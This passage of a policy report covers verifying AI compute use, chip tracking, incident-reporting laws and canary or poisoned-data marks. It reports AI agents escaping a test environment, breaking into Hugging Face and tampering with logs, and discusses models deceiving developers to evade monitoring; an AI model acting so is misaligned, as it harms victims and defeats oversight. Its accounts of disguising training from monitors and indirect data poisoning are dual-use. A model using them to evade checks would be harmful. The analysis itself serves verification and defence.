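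The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training, including training disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These figures are impressive, but they come from one chip running a small model, with an operator who did not adapt the disguise to the detector. They also depend on the verifier having a recording of only the declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson also describes two earlier studies that used labelled examples to teach software to recognise training. The software reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but its detection rate fell below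 half against some unfamiliar disguises.

A power meter is much less reliable for measuring how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden work that a power record can't rule out, as a percentage of the machine's capacity for declared work. Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a limit of 116% in the worst case. The limit can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. One deceptive schedule hid work equal to at least 41% of that capacity. With the most additional restrictions on the operator, the limit fell to 5.9%.

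This is because the energy per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the numbers involved and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. Even these limits assume a perfect meter and that the declared work really ran, which has to be checked separately. The limits are consistent with the H200 experiment, since a recognisable pattern of current can show that training took place without showing how many operations it involved.

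Verifiers also have to decide where to put the sensors. One for every AI chip would mean making and installing millions, while one for each rack would be cheaper but less precise. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a single meter for a whole facility, where the power supplies and any energy storage between the chips and the meter can filter out part of the signal. Total consumption is even less informative, because it can't show which large data centres do AI work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the load of 10,000 H100-class chips at about 10 megawatts and cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed that.

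### Rerunning a sample

To check a training run, the verifier takes two neighbouring snapshots of the model's weights and repeats the training between them. If the run was genuine, the repeated training should produce weights very close to the second snapshot. To check a model that answers requests, the verifier reruns a random sample of the requests.

A matching result doesn't quite prove that the prover did the declared work, because someone might construct a convincing record with less computation. Baker and colleagues list further tests that would make this harder. The verifier can require a random starting point and a random order of training data, and can check that each snapshot has memorised the most recent training data. Researchers have done only limited experiments with these tests. A random data order is also incompatible with training in which the model generates data as it trains,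 as in some reinforcement learning.

A prover might also exaggerate how much computing a genuine job needed, to account for hours when the chips were doing something else. The verifier would have to search the submitted code for unnecessary calculations, which Baker and colleagues consider one of the harder checks.

Reruns can also differ when nobody has cheated. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which it would round to 1,010. An AI chip performs enormous numbers of additions, and their order can depend on factors such as how many requests the chip is handling at once.

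This problem now looks more manageable for answering requests than it did a few years ago. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a prover can make exact reruns possible by recording the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has written an emulator that reproduces the rounding for a small model, but has not optimised it for speed. Exact reruns would also close most of the leak in the model's answers.

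### Machines that both sides can accept

The rerun needs a computer that can hold the prover's most valuable secrets and still produce a result the verifier trusts. Baker and colleagues propose a small trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and guards the cluster's chips, while the prover controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it, perhaps with a metal enclosure to block radio signals.

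The *System Overview*, a working draft published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, assumes greater distrust. Cankaya points out that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rival states would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The draft's design is therefore meant to work without a mutually trusted chip. Taps would record hashes of everything crossing the boundary of a group of AI chips, and the verifier would later choose random samples to check in a sealed room inside the prover's data centre.

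That room would contain at least three small clusters of different makes, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each would repeat the same check on the same data, and no result would leave the room unless all the clusters agreed. The AI chips doing the reruns are too complex for anyone to trust fully, so a much simpler device would supervise them. It would give a chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so that a compromised chip couldn't simply repeat it. The device would then compare the chip's answer with the prover's.

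Cankaya suggests an optional test of the chips' memory. The verifier fills the memory with random data and asks for randomly chosen pieces back within a deadline. If the machine returns them fast enough, it has little room left for a hidden model. Cryptographic proofs can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data, so they might eventually replace the sealed room. They are still slow. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

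The draft lists many unsolved problems and invites experts to correct it. The monitored group could be as small as a few hundred chips for answering requests, but it might have to include the whole cluster for training, unless engineers tapped the far busier links between chips. It is still unclear whether simple optical splitters work well enough on those links, how to install the verifier's equipment securely, and how to power it without opening a new channel for leaks.

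The two governments would also need a procedure for handling mismatches. A check could fail because of cheating, a software fault, or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. False accusations could destroy the agreement if the verifier treated every failure as a violation, but the checks would deter nobody if it accepted every excuse.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need simple, single-purpose verification devices in the data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where work could be rerun confidentially. Their conclusion allows for several unfavourable conditions, including military use of AI and rapid improvements in algorithms.

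Since then, the H200 experiment and Cankaya's emulator have made parts of the scheme more credible. But the *System Overview* still lists the first prototype of its whole system as future work, so the Oxford estimate depends on engineering that has barely begun.

### What 5 per cent of a month could hide

A site with 10,000 AI chips can supply 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier confirms 95 per cent of them, 360,000 remain unconfirmed, equal to 500 chips working all month.

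A remainder of 5 per cent would be a good result. It is slightly better than the 5.9 per cent that Kimpson and colleagues found for power measurements under the tightest restrictions, although their figure counts operations rather than chip-hours. The earlier mistake about utilisation, 40 per cent instead of 50, would hide more than three times as much as a 5 per cent remainder.

| Incident | Computing needed | Would it fit into 360,000 chip-hours? |
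|---|---|---|
| Concealed training run the size of Llama 3 (2024) | More than 21 million chip-hours | No, it is at least 59 times too large |
| Concealed training run the size of GPT-3 (2020) | About 88,000 chip-hours | Yes, four times over |
| Theft of model weights | Practically none for the copying | Yes |
| Agent outside its developer's control | Perhaps 24 chip-hours for an attack like the one on Hugging Face | Yes, thousands of times over |
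| Serious misuse of a deployed model | About four chip-seconds for one long answer | Yes, millions of times over |

The account is most effective at ruling out a very large training run. Cankaya and colleagues cite figures for a 54-day stretch of Llama 3's training, which Meta ran on 16,384 H100 chips. That stretch alone comes to 21.2 million chip-hours, which the 500 unexplained chips would need nearly five years to match. The GPT-3 figure comes from Shavit's estimate that training GPT-3 would occupy ten H100s for a year. Whether a run of that size matters depends on the limit the states have agreed.

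The protection weakens if the prover has many sites. Fifty-nine sites like this one, each 95 per cent verified, would leave as many chip-hours unverified every month as Meta used in those 54 days of training Llama 3. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. The verifier would therefore have to add up the unverified chip-hours across all of a prover's sites and over the year.

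Copying weights hardly uses the AI chips, so the chip-hours could balance perfectly on the day of a theft. A gateway that limits and fingerprints outgoing traffic would be more useful against theft than the account. The account might help later if the thief ran the model at a declared site. But at 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the 500 unexplained chips could produce a million tokens a second, so even a large service run in secret might need no more than those chips.

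The figure for the agent is only a rough illustration, because published estimates of what a runaway agent needs are hard to find. The reconstructed attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions. If the agents wrote 10,000 tokens for each action, which is probably an overestimate, they would have produced 176 million tokens. A cluster of 500 chips could generate that many in about three minutes, or 24 chip-hours. Reading files and earlier messages would add to this, but the total could grow a thousandfold and still fit easily within the sensors' margin of error. Baker and colleagues also expect that small deployments could go undetected for this reason.

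The agents' chip-hours belonged to a declared security test, so a more precise account of them would not have solved the problem. A rerun would have confirmed that the declared model produced those commands, but the verifier would have had to examine what the commands did to recognise an attack.

Misuse raises the same difficulty, because a provider that answers a customer's harmful request is still doing the work it declared. Cankaya considers totals inadequate for this reason and wants evidence of every workload, so that software in the sealed room can examine what the model was used for. Random checks are suited to large-scale misuse. With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation that affects one record in a thousand, but would almost certainly miss a single dangerous conversation among millions.

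The stored hashes could still help once someone knew where to look. After Hugging Face reported its break-in, an investigator could have demanded the traffic that left OpenAI's research systems between 9 and 13 July and used the hashes to check that nobody had altered it. The victim would still have had to notice the attack first. Harack and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their ratings. They expect states to be able to verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort, but they answer only "maybe" for agreements on detecting and responding to computing emergencies.

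## Mandatory telemetry and legal duties to keep logs

Most of the equipment for compute accounting exists only as a design or an experiment. But telemetry already runs on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's AI chips, and several governments require AI companies to keep logs or report serious incidents. What these measures can reveal depends largely on whether the data leave the company automatically or the company decides what to send, and on who receives the data.

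### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence is a free monitoring service for data-centre operators. The operator installs a small program on each computer that holds Nvidia chips. The program reads the chips' power use, temperature, utilisation, memory traffic, errors, and driver and firmware versions. It sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service, where the operator can view it on a dashboard. The program can't change anything on the machine, and Nvidia publishes the program's code so that customers can see what it sends. The service keeps the data for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, but the operator can choose a different period.

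Once a day, or on request, the service also checks that each chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. The service uses the attestation described earlier for this check and supports it only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Operators of the older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, can still send telemetry, but without the chip's signature to confirm where it came from.

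Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service does not record which model a chip is running, or for whom. Kimpson's experiment with the H200 suggests that a detailed enough record of a chip's power use could reveal a training run. But Nvidia offers the service for finding faults and idle machines, and its published description does not mention classifying the chips' work.

### How delay can bound a chip's location

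A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly must be close by. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server times the round trip:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip two milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 50% faster, and set the limit at 300 kilometres. Even at that speed, a reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

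A slow reply proves very little, because congestion or an indirect cable route can delay a message from a nearby chip. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away. With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each and narrow the chip's location to the area where the circles overlap.

The signature matters as much as the timing because, without it, a different computer could answer in the chip's place. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judged delay-based checks much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify. It also found that chipmakers could probably add them cheaply through software alone.

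It is unclear how far Fleet Intelligence relies on this method. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. The user guide describes a simpler method, in which the operator assigns each machine to a "compute zone" such as a data centre, state or country. The zone is only the operator's declaration, so a verifier would still need a way to check it.

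### From optional to compulsory

When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it said that installation was optional and that its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that Nvidia therefore could not disable a smuggled chip that appeared in the data, though it could probably work out how the chip had got there. The service became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia then reportedly made joining it a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

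On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the service compulsory for "neoclouds" (specialist cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, will use customers' records of where their chips are, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*. The service covers more than 100,000 chips so far, fewer than the 450,000 that, by one estimate, smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025.

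Nvidia left several important points open. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists them:

- when the requirement starts
- which generations of chip it covers
- what happens to a cloud company that refuses
- whether the Commerce Department will receive data outside its audits
- how many chips Nvidia has sold in total, without which nobody can tell what share the 100,000 represents.

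The fourth point matters most for revealing incidents. If the department sees data only during an audit, it has to suspect something first.

A smuggler is also unlikely to leave the monitoring program running, so the trace of a diverted chip may be that its reports stop. Reports would also stop if the chip broke or a technician removed it for repair, so somebody would have to visit the site to find out why. Nvidia says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

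Some customers seem willing to accept the monitoring if it helps them buy chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would install the monitoring tool if that helped win approval for sales (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). But he worried that the wider US rules would slow business with honest customers and cast suspicion on an entire region.

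Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect smuggling but said no company could stop it alone.

### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

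The most thorough recent comparison is *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise explained it in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team compared five ways of finding out where an exported chip is:

- inspectors visit the site
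- the owner sends chips in for inspection
- the owner shows the chips on video
- the owner keeps an inventory with management software
- the chip's position comes from satellites, from the networks it connects to, or from the timing of its replies.

CSET judged each method by whether outsiders could verify it, how accurate it was, how well it resisted cheating and whether it was repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. Fleet Intelligence, as its user guide describes it, looks most like inventory software, so it might not meet CSET's criteria without trustworthy timing.

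The researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips the two remaining methods, inspections and pings, would find per dollar. Inspections never found more than pings. That is a strong result given how many of the inputs were uncertain, but it concerns only relative cost. Feldgoise said that nobody can know how much smuggling either method would deter, and recommended using inspections to follow up on what the pings reveal.

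CSET estimates that pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, Voltgrid News reports. At the speed of light in fibre, an unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond can cause an error of that size. Pings therefore can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. An adversary with enough resources might also make a chip appear to be elsewhere.

A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company's customers or helping to train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. That claim is hard to accept for occasional pings, given the CSET and IAPS studies, but the Singapore example is a sound objection to relying on location alone.

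### The Chip Security Act and the remote-access rule

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make location checks on chips a legal requirement. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the bill's first version, which would also have required exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorisation.

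In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that go abroad within a year of the bill becoming law, to allow reliable checks on whether the chips have reached a forbidden destination. The department could choose pings, or it could accept periodic inspections or company statements instead. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner might have time to move the evidence. That is a fair reading, though the department could still make the inspections unannounced.

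The mechanism has to use techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, so the dispute over feasibility could decide how strict the rule is. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic House member and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarises the interview. Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account.

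Foster's account is one side's memory of a private conversation, but the independent studies reach similar conclusions. Nvidia's decision to impose location checks on foreign customers also makes it harder for the industry to argue that such checks are impossible.

The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026. Newsroom America lists it among three chip bills that lawmakers were considering adding to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding several chip-export measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, counts three bills, presumably the same three, and says Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed.

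On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, from training advanced models on American chips in other countries' data centres. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the main duties. Exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence because the department considers the risk of diversion there unusually high.

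As Johnson describes it, the rule includes no telemetry. It produces records of who rents a chip, which pings can't provide, but the company compiles them and a customer can lie. Records and pings together could give investigators a lead on a concealed training run, for example if a cluster in Malaysia had an unfamiliar owner and its chips had stopped reporting. They would reveal almost nothing about stolen weights, runaway agents or misuse, because those incidents can happen on chips that are where they should be and rented by a customer with valid paperwork.

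### Log-keeping and incident reports in the European Union

The other set of duties falls on the companies that build and use AI. The European Union's AI Act requires them to keep logs and report incidents. The logging duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess credit. These systems must record events automatically throughout their lives, and the companies that supply and use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs stay with the companies unless an authority demands them.

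If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, its supplier must tell the authority of the member state where it happened. An incident is serious under the Act if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The supplier must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted.

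These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

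A voluntary code of practice, which most of the large American developers have signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. It explicitly covers the theft of weights and a model copying itself out of the developer's systems. It is one of the few instruments now in use that would require a report of stolen weights before anyone had suffered physical harm.

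### American and Chinese rules

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if they lead to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even if no one is injured, provided that this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

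New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law, but it shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and requires reports to go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would replace both states' reporting rules with a national one. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI named its models as the source of the attack on Hugging Face. Developers above 10²⁶ operations would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to weights, loss of control of a model, or a model that deceived its developer to get around controls. They would have to report these incidents to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department even if no one was harmed.

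The bill is much weaker on what happens next. A report would have to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use. The new office would start from the developer's own account and could not demand documents or compel anyone to answer questions to check it. The bill has two other reporting routes that don't depend on the developer's decision to report. Roughly five of the largest developers would have to retain an independent body to assess them continuously, and that body would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government. Any member of the public, including a developer's own staff, could also use a confidential reporting channel, but the bill does not protect employees who use it from losing their jobs.

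China has no single equivalent. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Under 2023 rules for generative AI services open to the public, a provider that finds a user breaking the law with its service must act against the user, keep a record and report to the authorities. Since November 2025, operators have also had to report significant cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. These deadlines are far shorter than the Western ones, but a company still has to notice the incident and recognise that it qualifies. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company uses only internally, and OpenAI's agents were running internally.

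| Measure | How the data leave the company | Who receives them | Incidents it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Automatically | Nvidia, and the US Commerce Department through audits | Concealed training, indirectly, through missing or misplaced chips |
| Chip Security Act (bill) | Automatically if the department chooses pings | Exporters and the Commerce Department | The same |
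| Commerce rule of November 2026 | Company investigates customers and applies for licences | Commerce Department | Concealed training by a foreign customer |
| EU rules for high-risk systems (postponed) | Company keeps logs and reports serious harm | National authority, then the Commission | Misuse or malfunction that causes harm |
| EU rules for the largest models | Company notifies and reports | AI Office | Large training runs if declared, theft and loss of control if serious, harmful misuse |
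| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Company reports | State offices | Theft or loss of control that injures someone, some deception by models, catastrophic misuse |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Company reports; outside assessors and members of the public can too | Commerce Department | Theft, loss of control and deception, even without harm |
| Chinese rules | Company keeps logs and reports | Chinese authorities | Misuse of public services, and intrusions, possibly including theft of weights |

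None of the reporting laws would expose a training run that the developer was determined to hide, because the duty to report depends on the amount of training, which the developer measures itself. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the United States government about very large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What the reporting laws would have changed in July 2026

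On a plain reading, SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report the incident involving its agents, because nobody died or was injured. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs might count as deceiving the developer, but lawyers could dispute whether they showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the agents' escape from their test environment would probably have counted as a loss of control, which OpenAI would have had to report.

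However, the bill would not necessarily have required an earlier report. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July and disclosed this the next day, well within 72 hours. If the bill's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, as California's does, the law would not have required a report during the week before, when the agents had already attacked but OpenAI didn't know.

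A legal duty to report would make more difference when no victim can publish its own account first. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might have learned of it only through a legally required report. Even then, someone at the company would have had to notice the incident, decide that it met the legal definition and accept the embarrassment of reporting it.

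### A flight recorder for AI

In *AI needs the equivalent of the 'black box' in aviation* (2025), Dewey Murdick, then the head of CSET, and Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, called for a "flight data recorder" that would capture important information when an AI system goes wrong. They would combine it with compulsory reports of high-risk incidents and a confidential channel for voluntary ones, with no punishment for those who come forward. They argue that the whole industry could then learn from each failure, as airlines do.

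The article gives no specification for the recorder, and AI systems vary far more than aircraft. A modern American airliner's recorder stores at least 88 measurements, such as altitude, heading and the position of the controls. A comparable minimum for an AI agent might be the model version, its instructions, the commands it ran and any human approvals. Petrie and Aarne's sealed log, which would open only after an incident, would keep such a record out of the agent's reach. However, their device would monitor the AI chip, and an agent's commands mostly run on other hardware. A recorder for a chatbot would be more contentious because it would hold every user's private conversations.

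Such a recorder would be valuable for investigating incidents but poorly suited to revealing them. A crash is obvious, and the recorder then helps investigators work out the cause. OpenAI already had records of what its agents had done, but between 13 and 19 July it had no sign that it should look at them. A flight recorder would not have changed that unless software or a person was also checking the record as it grew.

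Aviation's success with flight recorders also depends on who has the right to examine them. In the United States, Congress gave the National Transportation Safety Board the power to investigate crashes and compel evidence. The government created a similar board for cyberattacks in 2022, but no law established it and it could not compel evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating the hacking of American telephone companies. Without an investigator whose powers are secure in law, an AI system's logs could easily go unread by anyone outside the company.

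### Who else would learn of it

Countries also share information about aircraft accidents. Under the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the country where a serious accident happens notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, and each may send a representative to take part in the investigation. A foreign government with a stake in the crash therefore hears of it from an official source and can follow the evidence.

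Most of the AI measures do not require the first recipient to share the information it receives. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to Nvidia, and the US Commerce Department receives some of the data through audits. The government of the country where the chips are located has no automatic right to see the data. California's emergency office may forward a report to the federal government, but SB 53 does not require it to, and the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. China's authorities receive reports from Chinese companies. The European Union has gone furthest. A national authority that learns of a serious incident with a high-risk system will have to immediately notify the Commission, which serves 27 countries, but this duty does not extend to notifying anyone outside the EU.

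If an AI agent from an American or Chinese laboratory got into a hospital network in Brazil, the laboratory might report the loss of control to its own government within hours. Brazil would still have only what the hospital's technicians could find in their own logs, unless the laboratory or its government shared more.

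## Planted data that reveals copying, training or intrusion

If a developer plants recognisable material, called canary data, in its own data beforehand, it can sometimes detect copying in another country without seeing anyone else's records. A random string in a collection of text may resurface in a model trained on that text. A slight bias in a chatbot's choice of words can pass into any model trained on its answers. A fake file or password can set off an alarm when someone opens the file or tries the password.

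### The BIG-bench canary string

BIG-bench is a collection of test tasks for language models that researchers released in 2022. If copies of the tests got into a model's training data, the model could score well by remembering the answers. The organisers therefore put a long random string in the test files so that developers could leave out any document containing it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that other benchmarks adopted the idea, and that many included BIG-bench's string within their own so that developers who filtered for it would also remove their tests.

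The organisers meant the string as a label for filters, but it is also a trace. It has 32 hexadecimal digits, so there are 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible strings of that length. A program that tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. A model that writes out the right one must have been trained on text containing it or have looked it up on the web during the conversation, so a tester has to rule out a web lookup.

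GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all reproduced the string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers from Gemini's reproduction of it that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The evidence doesn't support that much, because people also put the string in blog posts about AI testing, for example above a transcript of a model working through test problems. It could have entered the training data through any of those pages.

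Google's filtering makes this explanation more plausible. Dave Orr has confirmed that Google does not filter by canary string and uses other methods to keep benchmarks out of its training data. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini wrote under *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* that these methods look for the benchmark questions themselves, and should catch a copied question with or without the string. If they work as described, Gemini could have learned the string from pages that contained no questions.

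Asking a model to reproduce the tests themselves gives better evidence. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes an experiment on 19 benchmark tasks, in which the base version of GPT-4 recalled large portions of the code for four of them. A model's failure to produce the canary string proves very little, because it can learn from a document without memorising every line.

### Marks that never appear in the training data

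A developer can easily filter out a known string, or stop its model from repeating training text word for word. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, looked for a mark that a model would learn without ever having seen it. Their method, indirect data poisoning, has four steps:

1. The owner of a dataset picks a secret prompt and a short secret response, both made of random tokens. Neither goes into the dataset.
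2. Using a model of its own, the owner works out how training on the secret pair would change the weights. It then searches for other texts that would push the weights in the same direction.
3. The owner scatters those texts through the dataset before publishing it.
4. Later, the owner gives a suspect model the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the 20 that the model considers most likely to come next.

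The model in the experiment had a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, so a random token has a chance of 20/49,136, or about 1 in 2,457, of being in the top 20. For a response of five tokens, the chance that all five are there is

(20/49,136)⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Because the owner drew the response at random, this holds for any model that never saw the dataset, however good the model is.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights. Less than 0.005 per cent of the training text carried the mark, and the models did as well as unmarked ones on standard tests. With four secrets, the chance that a model not trained on marked text would match the largest model's result was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Further training on a billion tokens of unmarked text did not affect detection.

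These models are tiny by current standards, but the method might work on bigger ones, because larger models picked up the secrets more readily and the total amount of marked text seemed to matter more than its share of the training data. However, the marked texts read as gibberish, so a quality filter can catch them. The calculation is exact only if the owner knows how the suspect model splits text into tokens, and the method can't protect a dataset that is already public.

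In *SIGIL*, Weinberg (2026) proposes marks that people can read without noticing anything odd, such as a rare word, an invented technical phrase or an identifier in a code comment. The owner later compares the probability the suspect model assigns to these marks with the probability it assigns to similar phrases that the owner never planted. In 36,000 simulated trials, the test caught between 33 and 78 per cent of models treated as trained on marked documents. Weinberg trained no actual models. The simulator drew the scores at random and raised them by an assumed amount whenever a model had supposedly seen the marks. The results therefore depend heavily on that assumption, and justify only trying the method on real models.

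### Word choices that pass from teacher to student

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Companies routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a rival can also do it without permission. Some developers now hide their models' written reasoning to make distillation harder. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, by Xu, Robey and colleagues, points out that this leaves users with less idea of how a model reached its answer. A mark in the answers might make copying detectable, though it wouldn't prevent it.

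The usual approach uses a "green list", which is half the vocabulary, selected using a secret key and the last two tokens of the text. The list changes with each pair of tokens, so no word looks unusually common to a reader. The teacher model outputs green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a student trained on enough of its answers acquires some of the same bias.

To test a suspect model, the teacher's owner gives it many pieces of text to continue. The owner uses the key to work out the green list for each and measures *g*, the average probability that the next token is green. The starting assumption, which statisticians call the null hypothesis, is that the suspect's choices have nothing to do with the key. In that case *g* should be close to 0.5. Xu and colleagues show that, with *n* pieces of text, the chance of getting a value as high as *g* is at most

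*p* = exp(−2*n*(*g* − 0.5)²).

Suppose the suspect chooses green tokens 52 per cent of the time. With 1,000 pieces of text, *p* is 0.45, so the bias could easily be chance, but with 10,000 pieces *p* falls to 0.0003. Even a slight bias can be strong evidence if the owner can ask enough questions.

The p-value is the chance that an innocent model would give a result at least as strong as the one observed, not the chance that the tested model is innocent. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent models that a test wrongly flags, and the tester controls it by choosing a cut-off for the p-value. With a cut-off of 0.05, the test will wrongly flag, on average, up to five in a hundred innocent models.

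False positives can be a serious problem if most suspects are innocent. Suppose an investigator tests 100 models, ten of which trained on marked data, with a 78 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the best result in Weinberg's simulations. On average, the test would flag about eight of the ten and between four and five of the other 90, so more than a third of the accusations would be false. A government planning to accuse a foreign company publicly would want a far stricter cut-off.

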